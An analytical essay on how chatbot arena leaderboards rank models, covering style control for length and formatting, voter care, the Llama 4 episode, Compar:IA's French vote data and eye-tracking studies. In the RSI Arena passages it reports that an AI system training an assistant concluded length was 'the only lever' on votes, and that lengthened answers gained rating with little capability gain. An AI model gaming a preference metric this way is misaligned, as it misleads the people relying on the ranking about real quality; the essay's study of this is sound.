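The predicted odds depend only on the difference in strength between the two models. Odds multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 6 to 1. Arena can therefore rank models that have never been compared directly. It estimates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

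Rating each model with a single number is a simplification. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the method predicts. They suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

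### Adding length and formatting

In August 2024 the operators added an adjustment, style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds four terms to the formula:

log odds that A wins = βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature: length, headers, bold text or lists. For length, LMSYS first divided the difference by the combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that features with different ranges could be compared. Each γ, or style coefficient, estimates how strongly its feature is associated with winning.

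LMArena estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. Each model has a single strength across all its comparisons, so the length coefficient depends on whether a model does better against the same opponents when its answer is relatively long. The adjusted ranking then uses only the strengths (β), as if both answers in every pair had the same style.

The table compares the 2024 coefficients with newer ones from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applied the method to a smaller arena of its own. Ten AI systems each trained a chat assistant, and people voted on the assistants online and at a research conference in October 2026. The systems then used the votes to train their assistants further, and people voted again.

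| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that, between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale should win 56 per cent of the time. The 2024 coefficient for lists implies only 51 per cent. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was due to the length of the answers that contained them.

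Lists seem to have mattered more in the 2026 arena, but its estimates are imprecise because they rest on about 1,900 votes in all. The 95 per cent interval for length in the first round runs from −0.04 to 0.37.

Modest coefficients can still move models a long way when many of them have similar scores. These are some of the changes in overall rank that LMSYS published in 2024:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
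|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control began as an optional view. According to Huang and colleagues, the leaderboard has shown it by default since May 2025. Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard that August, after noticing that style had different effects there.

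In the 2026 arena, NVIDIA's own version of the model that all ten assistants had started from scored 1,182 before the adjustment for style, and the best of the ten scored 1,161. The adjustment erased that 21-point lead, leaving the two level at 1,094 and 1,095.

Whether such changes make a ranking fairer depends on why longer answers win. An answer that includes its reasoning may be both longer and better, in which case the adjustment takes away credit the model deserves. LMSYS acknowledged that it had only observed votes and had not varied length experimentally. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the same method to the French arena, warns against reading the adjusted score as "pure skill".

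*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) estimated the coefficients for questions about images. Length had a coefficient of 0.46 when people asked for a caption, but only 0.19 for homework and 0.20 for coding. The ELM would predict this if people rely less on length when they can check an answer. But a longer description of a picture may also be a better one, whereas a homework problem usually needs only the right solution, so the difference doesn't establish whether voters use length as a surface cue.

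After further training, the typical answer from the worst-rated assistant in the 2026 arena grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its adjusted score had been 207 points below that of NVIDIA's version and was now 35 points below. Its short answers may have left out useful content, or the adjustment may not have removed all of the advantage of longer answers.

### Two crowds that cast the same votes

Even if style control measured the effect of length perfectly, it could not show whether voters were careful, because its coefficients describe all the voters together and very different groups of voters can produce the same coefficients.

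In a hypothetical arena, careful voters cast 40 per cent of the votes and cursory voters cast 60 per cent. When one answer is longer but worse, careful voters choose it 20 per cent of the time and cursory voters 70 per cent, so it wins half of all votes (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50). In a second hypothetical arena, every voter gives moderate weight to both quality and length. The table adds two other kinds of comparison, also with invented figures.

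| The answer in question | Careful voters choose it | Cursory voters choose it | First arena overall | Second arena, every voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer but worse | 20% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Longer and equally good | 55% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Equally long but worse | 15% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The totals match in every row, so style control would give both arenas the same length coefficient, about 0.85. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not distinguish them, but the difference matters for improving the ranking. If the first arena could exclude its cursory voters, the longer but worse answer would win only 20 per cent of the time, whereas the second arena has no such group to exclude.

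Following individual voters would help, but the data Arena has released do not always allow it. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its Arena data do not identify voters. An older log contains codes based on voters' network addresses, but most people vote too rarely for anyone to estimate their habits. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 243,000 votes, an average of 2.7 each.

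### How voters compare with people who checked

To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge the answers from 160 battles without knowing which models had written them. These experts were told to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The battles matched GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, against two weaker ones.

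The figures in brackets show how often two judges would agree if each picked GPT-4 Turbo at random, but as often as they actually did. They are calculated from the published win rates and ignore ties.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters and first expert | Voters and second expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% (75%) | 77.8% (73%) | 89.8% (79%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% (67%) | 83.1% (71%) | 79.4% (76%) |

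Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. The raw figures exaggerate how closely voters agreed with the experts, and the experts with each other, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles whoever was judging. On the Llama battles, voters agreed with the first expert no more often than expected by chance.

Voters also chose GPT-4 Turbo over Llama less often than the experts did, 81 per cent of the time compared with 87 and 89 per cent. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This fits the idea that voters checked less, although the experts also had a search engine and were told to use it.

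In VisionArena, which covered a wider range of models, voters agreed with PhD students 72 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The students agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time. But the students were giving their own preferences, so some of this agreement could come from both groups liking longer answers.

Volunteers with more knowledge also make mistakes. *SciArena* (2025), which describes an arena for questions about scientific literature, reports a review of 133 votes from researchers. The reviewers judged 74 per cent of the votes clearly reasonable, 17 per cent debatable and 9 per cent wrong. They also wrote the paper, so they may have judged their own platform's voters leniently.

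Chatbot Arena's voters show no sign of having become less attentive during 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. If people had been paying less attention, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have drifted towards half. In 2024 it stayed flat, though attention could have been low all year. The share of votes in which people rated both answers bad also rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. People may have begun to read more closely, or may just have come to expect more.

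Huang and colleagues measured care more directly in their 2026 arena. They counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they applied other checks as well. In the first round, 394 of 1,685 votes (23 per cent) failed. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic. Relying on such easy checks alone would have made almost all the votes seem careful.

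The longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive votes that remained. That share rose from 57 per cent when the two answers were similar in length to 81 per cent when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. So people who had time to read both answers still tended to choose the longer one, though some may have skimmed, and some of the very short answers were probably inadequate.

### What careless votes do to a ranking

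Zhao and colleagues tested how many careless votes it takes to distort a ranking. They took 55,000 real Chatbot Arena votes, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random ones. They then checked the effect on three of the 64 models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

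When 10 per cent of the votes were random, two of the three models moved by five places. But the three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the battles, so each rank was based on few votes. Llama 2 13B fell two places at 5 per cent and rose five at 10 per cent, which looks more like noise than a bias for or against it. Rankings based on more votes should be less sensitive to purely random carelessness.

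Careless votes that favour longer answers would not average out in this way, and the experiment did not include them. Zhao and colleagues also had no way to estimate how many real voters are careless, so the 10 per cent figure is an assumption. Their point that careless votes are hard to detect is better supported, because even four students who had unlimited time and wanted to do well agreed very little on open-ended questions.

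First place can depend on very few votes, even when no voters are careless. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* describes a method for finding the votes whose removal would change the rankings most. Removing 0.003 per cent of the votes on Chatbot Arena, chosen by this method, was enough to change which model came first, though this is a worst case.

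In September 2025, Arena began removing votes it considered arbitrary, from people whose voting patterns were statistically unusual. An earlier method from Chiang and colleagues compared each person's votes with past votes on the same models. In a small test, it caught 13 of 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. Comparing people's votes with those of others may catch people who click at random, but it is much less likely to catch people who always choose the longer answer, because their votes will look normal if many others do the same.

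### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on the leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked around 32nd.

LMArena also released more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. Many of the model's answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emojis, and LMArena's early analysis suggested that style and tone were important factors. But style control lowered the model only from second to fifth. The four features it adjusted for did not include emojis or tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended version of style control that also adjusts for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

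The gap between the two versions shows that a company can gain many places by tuning a model to please voters. Careful voters could also have produced this gap, because they may enjoy a friendly answer too, and the tuning may have improved the content. The experimental version's appeal lasted beyond its first few days. It still came ninth without style control in votes that LMArena released that July, as the example in its *Arena-Rank* shows.

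*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published later in April, argued that the problem went beyond Meta. It criticised undisclosed private testing, which let some companies try several versions of a model and publish only the best score. The Decoder reported that LMArena disputed the study's claims.

Picking the best of several versions inflates a score even if every voter is careful, because one version will usually score high by luck. It also favours whichever version has the style that voters like most. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on them after release.

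### Do voters skim?

Surge AI makes the harshest criticism of Arena's voters, claiming that "random Internet users spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite". Surge has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells human ratings and has launched a rival leaderboard graded by experts.

Two seconds is too short to judge most answers. In early 2024, the average answer on Chatbot Arena was 269 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so reading two of them would take about 100 seconds. But the two-second figure in Surge's article is a jibe, not a measurement, and Zhao and colleagues knew of no study of how an average voter behaves.

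The comparisons with experts do not refute Surge either. Voters may have preferred GPT-4 Turbo because they read its answers carefully, or because a better model's answers also tend to look better. An arena could provide more evidence by publishing how long people take to vote and whether quick voters favour longer answers more than slow voters do.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, argues that people find it hard to recognise when someone is smarter than they are. Even diligent voters may therefore struggle to rank models that know more than they do. In the ELM's terms, voters' ability would then fall as models improve, even if their motivation stayed the same.

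Arena's operators reply partly by saying that good evaluation should reflect ordinary people's experience and "not just expert opinion". If the votes are meant to show which answer people like, a vote for a clear layout is not a mistake. This defence works well for a holiday itinerary but less well for a medical question, where the person asking would usually prefer a correct answer to a pleasant one.

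Arena has also begun to measure things other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The rankings are based partly on whether users download the files an agent produces or have to ask it to try again. Like the intention to buy in the razor experiment, this behaviour may depend less on appearance than a vote does.

According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a service launched in July 2026 ranks models automatically, using AI judges trained on millions of Arena votes. If voters favored longer answers just for their length, the judges may learn to do the same.

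## Compar:IA: formatting and votes in short and long conversations

Compar:IA, the French government's arena, publishes data on how many questions a user had asked before voting, so researchers can compare votes cast after a single pair of answers with votes cast after a longer conversation, when people may have been paying more attention. Style control on LMArena cannot separate careful voters from cursory ones in this way.

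The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened the site in October 2024. *compar:IA* reports more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Voters need no account and receive no pay, ranking or badge. After voting, they learn which models wrote the answers and get an estimate of the energy used.

Voters may have less at stake on Compar:IA than on LMArena. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital-skills platform was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. A pupil who asks a question only because a teacher required it has little need for the answer, although a class that discusses the two answers may read them closely. Users also tend to avoid confidential or work-related questions because the government may publish what they type. Nobody knows how many votes come from classrooms, since the site doesn't collect users' ages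 or occupations.

### What the voter could see

*What Wins a Vote?*, dated 30 September 2026, analyses 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner. The main results cover 116 models. One of its three authors works for the arena.

In 11 per cent of these conversations, people carried on chatting after they voted. The researchers therefore joined together and measured only the answers each model had given up to the vote, so that no vote was linked to text written after it. They also removed any hidden reasoning that the models had produced before answering.

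They then applied a version of style control with more features than LMArena's. One of the new features is vocabulary variety. To measure it, they calculated the share of distinct words in every run of 50 consecutive words in an answer, then averaged those shares. Unlike a count of distinct words, this average is almost uncorrelated with the answer's length.

The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

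| Feature | Formatting features only | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% (16.0 to 22.4) | +11.0% (8.8 to 13.6) |
| Headers | +9.1% (3.0 to 12.6) | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% (4.5 to 9.0) | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Length | not included | +8.3% (5.7 to 10.6) |
| Vocabulary variety | not included | +16.8% (14.9 to 18.9) |

These effects are small for a single vote. If two models are equally strong, 19 per cent higher odds raise one model's chance of winning from 50 to 54 per cent, and 11 per cent higher odds raise it to 53 per cent. The estimate for bold is lower in the second column mainly because longer answers tend to contain more bold text.

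The figure for length probably understates how often longer answers win. The second column also adjusts for the share of distinct words in the whole answer, which automatically falls as an answer gets longer, so this adjustment removes some of length's association with winning. Length had the largest coefficient of any feature in the model without the language measures.

Length also mattered far more among short answers. One standard deviation of extra length went with 45 per cent higher odds of winning the vote when answers were shorter than the median, and 6 per cent higher odds when they were longer. This could be because voters wanted complete answers and very short ones are more likely to leave something out. But voters could also have been using length as a cue, since an extra 100 words is easier to notice next to a short answer than next to a long one.

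### After one question and after several

About 89 per cent of the votes came after a single question. The next table divides the votes by the number of questions the user had asked, with all the features included.

| Feature | One question | Two or more | Is the change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% | Yes |
| Headers | +8.6% | +3.5% | Yes |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% | No |
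| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% | No |

The elaboration likelihood model (ELM) could explain why bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. People who ask a second question are probably more interested in the answer, and have often read enough of the first answer to follow it up. Voters can see bold text before reading, so it should matter less to those who read more carefully. They can notice vocabulary variety only by reading, and its association with winning barely changed.

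Other features fit this explanation less well. Voters can also see length at a glance, but its association with winning fell only slightly. In a model with only formatting features, the association for lists barely changed (from +9.0 to +7.8 per cent) and the one for emoji grew (from +2.4 to +6.0 per cent). If people in longer conversations generally cared less about appearance, all of these associations should have fallen.

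Vocabulary variety is also a poor measure of argument quality. An answer can use varied vocabulary and still be wrong, and the measure may partly reflect technical terms. Even if it did measure quality, the ELM predicts that quality matters more to careful readers, but the association between variety and votes stayed about the same in longer conversations. The size of the association after one question suggests that many of those voters read at least part of the answers, although a paragraph or two might be enough to notice repetitive prose.

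The way the researchers counted formatting could also have produced some of the fall. Suppose one model uses five more bold phrases per answer than its rival. The difference is 5 phrases after one question and 15 after three. If voters prefer the model with more bold text equally strongly in both cases, the advantage per phrase will seem to have fallen by two-thirds. Vocabulary variety is an average, so it does not add up across answers.

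The overall estimate for bold gives some support to this explanation. Nine votes in ten came after a single question, so the estimate would be expected to be about 14 per cent, but it was 11. Longer conversations would lower it this much if they contained larger differences in formatting and so had more influence on the estimate. But counting cannot fully explain the fall, because emoji build up too and their association rose. Dividing each count by the number of answers would show how much of the fall remains.

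Another problem is that users decide whether to continue a conversation. Someone impressed by a neatly formatted answer may vote at once, while someone who finds the two answers hard to separate may ask another question. Votes in longer conversations would then come disproportionately from people whom formatting had failed to convince, even if nobody read more carefully as the conversation went on. When the researchers allowed the effect of formatting to differ by subject, the effect of bold still fell by the same amount, but users who continue may differ from those who vote at once in many other ways.

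### Bold as a guide to the reader

The researchers suggest another explanation, which they call signalling. Headings and bold type can show readers what matters and how a text is organised. They cite a 2018 review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that such signals helped people learn from teaching materials and drew their attention to the relevant parts.

On this account, formatting is most useful when a voter has little else to judge by. After several questions, the voter has also seen how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections, so a clear layout adds less. Even a voter who read both first answers in full could prefer the one whose main points were easier to find.

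The review doesn't directly support the part of the explanation about longer conversations, as the researchers acknowledge. It tested whether signals were less helpful to people who already knew more about the subject, and found no such difference. This result doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because knowing a subject is different from having seen more of a conversation.

Some results by task suggest that voters care whether formatting suits the answer, rather than simply rewarding it. Code blocks, which set computer code apart from the surrounding text, were associated with 13 per cent higher odds of winning on coding questions and 6 per cent lower odds on writing tasks. But the researchers sorted the tasks by keyword and had not checked how accurate the sorting was.

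Bold had its strongest associations with winning in politics (+64 per cent) and law (+44 per cent), and one of its weakest in education (+15 per cent). The estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise, and the researchers advise against reading much into the order, so it does not establish that people rely on bold where they cannot judge the content. Bold also had a fairly strong association with winning on coding tasks (+28 per cent), even though voters can often test the answer.

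### Does adjusting for formatting give a better ranking?

Removing the influence of formatting should bring the ranking closer to independent measures of what models can do if formatting mostly misleads voters, but should make the ranking worse if formatting mostly reflects good answers. Whether to make this adjustment matters because it can change a model's rank a lot. On 27 July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first on Compar:IA's public leaderboard and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

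The researchers compared three versions of their ranking with seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or combinations of such sets. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings put the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Models | No adjustment | Formatting | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
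| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with every benchmark, but none of the differences was significant. For the Epoch index, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −0.08 to +0.05. The seven results are not independent, because they use the same votes and many of the same models. The Epoch comparison includes neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium, so it cannot show whether their large moves were improvements.

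Even if removing the influence of formatting clearly made the ranking agree less with the benchmarks, this would not prove that voters use formatting sensibly. Models with higher ratings in this arena also use more formatting. If the most capable models happen to use a lot of bold, a completely irrational liking for bold would push them up the ranking and bring it closer to the benchmarks. The benchmarks also test skills such as advanced mathematics, whereas a voter might reasonably prefer a clear explanation of a simple point.

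RSI Arena, the 2026 experiment in which ten AI systems each trained a chat assistant, is similarly inconclusive. In the first round, where ratings were based on 795 votes, the correlation between the assistants' ratings and their benchmark results was 0.73 before adjusting for style and 0.72 after. In the second round, it was 0.19 before and 0.30 after. Huang and colleagues note that with only ten assistants, a correlation below about 0.65 could be due to chance.

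The role of bold is also unclear from RSI Arena's results. In the first round, lists and bold had larger coefficients than length, but in the second, length had the largest coefficient and bold had no detectable effect. The two intervals for bold overlap (0.03 to 0.45 and −0.16 to 0.16), so chance could explain the change. The coefficients aren't directly comparable with the French ones, because RSI Arena measured relative differences in style, as LMArena does, while the French study measured absolute differences. RSI Arena's data also can't be used to test the French result on longer conversations, because only 86 of its 1,291 accepted first-round votes came from conversations with follow-up questions.

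RSI Arena shows how votes can reward changes that barely affect capability. One of the ten systems concluded from the first-round votes that length was "the only lever" for influencing them. The assistant whose answers lengthened most between the rounds also gained the most in adjusted rating, but its benchmark results closed only another 4 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and NVIDIA's version. Voters may still have had good reason to prefer its new answers, since the old ones were very short.

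### Watching people read

Researchers have begun to record how people read AI answers, mostly with paid participants rather than arena voters. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people on Prolific each compared ten pairs of answers. The text stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could estimate which words each person read and for how long.

Annotators often decided before reaching the end. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). In 54 per cent of trials, they reread part of an answer, most often the one they went on to choose.

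The heuristic-systematic model (HSM) would explain this as people stopping once they felt sure enough. Stopping early may be sensible when an answer is plainly bad from its first line, but people could miss an error in the last paragraph of the answer they prefer. Annotators who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since people who stop at the same point will miss the same errors.

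The method isn't suited to studying formatting, because blurring hides much of what a voter would normally see at a glance. Blurring also slows people down, and the instructions told participants to read carefully, so ordinary voters may well read less.

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) avoided the blurring by using eye-tracking equipment in a laboratory. Twenty-four people with at least a master's degree read pairs of answers, and their eyes moved differently over the answers they preferred than over the ones they rejected. But they saw the answers one after the other, so they could not compare layouts side by side. They could also skip questions they felt unqualified to judge, so they were probably better able to judge the answers they rated than Google's raters, whom GlobalLogic had told to stop skipping.

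*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) studied people in conditions closer to those of an arena. The researchers used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 crowd workers who chatted with AI models about topics of their choice, sometimes with two answers side by side. On average, the workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer, though some read steadily to the end and others barely read it at all. The researchers had already removed 24 workers for reasons such as poor summaries of the conversation, so careless reading was probably more common than in the remaining data.

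How people read also helped to predict which answer they preferred. A model given only the text of the question and answers predicted the preferred answer 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. One that also used eye and mouse movements was right 64 per cent of the time, partly because people read further into answers they liked. These results don't show whether reading further caused the preference or resulted from it.

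Chang and colleagues also randomly instructed some models to answer in bullet points. Knowing which models had received this instruction did not improve the predictions. But the instruction could have changed an answer's content as well as its layout, and it would not help predict the winner if it applied to both answers in a pair.

Everyone in the study had to ask at least three questions, so users could not choose to stop after the first. This avoids the selection problem in the French votes, and the data could show whether bullet points influence users less by the third question. The researchers analysed each question separately and left connections between questions for future work. With 695 side-by-side comparisons, the researchers could probably detect only a large change.

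### Changing the formatting at random

The French researchers call for a more direct experiment, in which an arena would randomly add or remove bold text and headings without changing the words. With users' consent, it would also record how long they spent on each answer or how they scrolled. If signalling explains the French result, formatting should change more votes after one question than after several.

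Nobody appears to have run this experiment yet, although the proposal is only two months old.

Randomly assigning formatting would show whether bold text itself wins votes. It would not fully explain the difference between short and long conversations if users still chose when to vote, because those who continued might differ from those who stopped. An arena could solve this by randomly asking for a vote after either the first or the third answer.

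Cursory reading would also make formatting matter more after one question, so votes alone could not distinguish it from signalling. Reading times would help, because people who use bold as a substitute for reading should vote sooner when one answer has it, while those who use it as a guide should spend more of their time on the bold passages. Researchers could also put a factual error in some of those passages. People who use bold as a guide should catch the error more often than when the same sentence is in ordinary type. For people who only glance at the layout, bold should still help the answer win.

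The experiment would need many votes because the effects are small. The French estimates for bold correspond to winning about 53.7 per cent of votes after one question and 50.8 per cent after several. If randomly assigned formatting had effects of that size, an arena would need roughly 4,700 votes from short conversations and as many from long ones for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between them. Compar:IA collected 15,552 votes from longer conversations in under two years, so it could collect enough in about six months.
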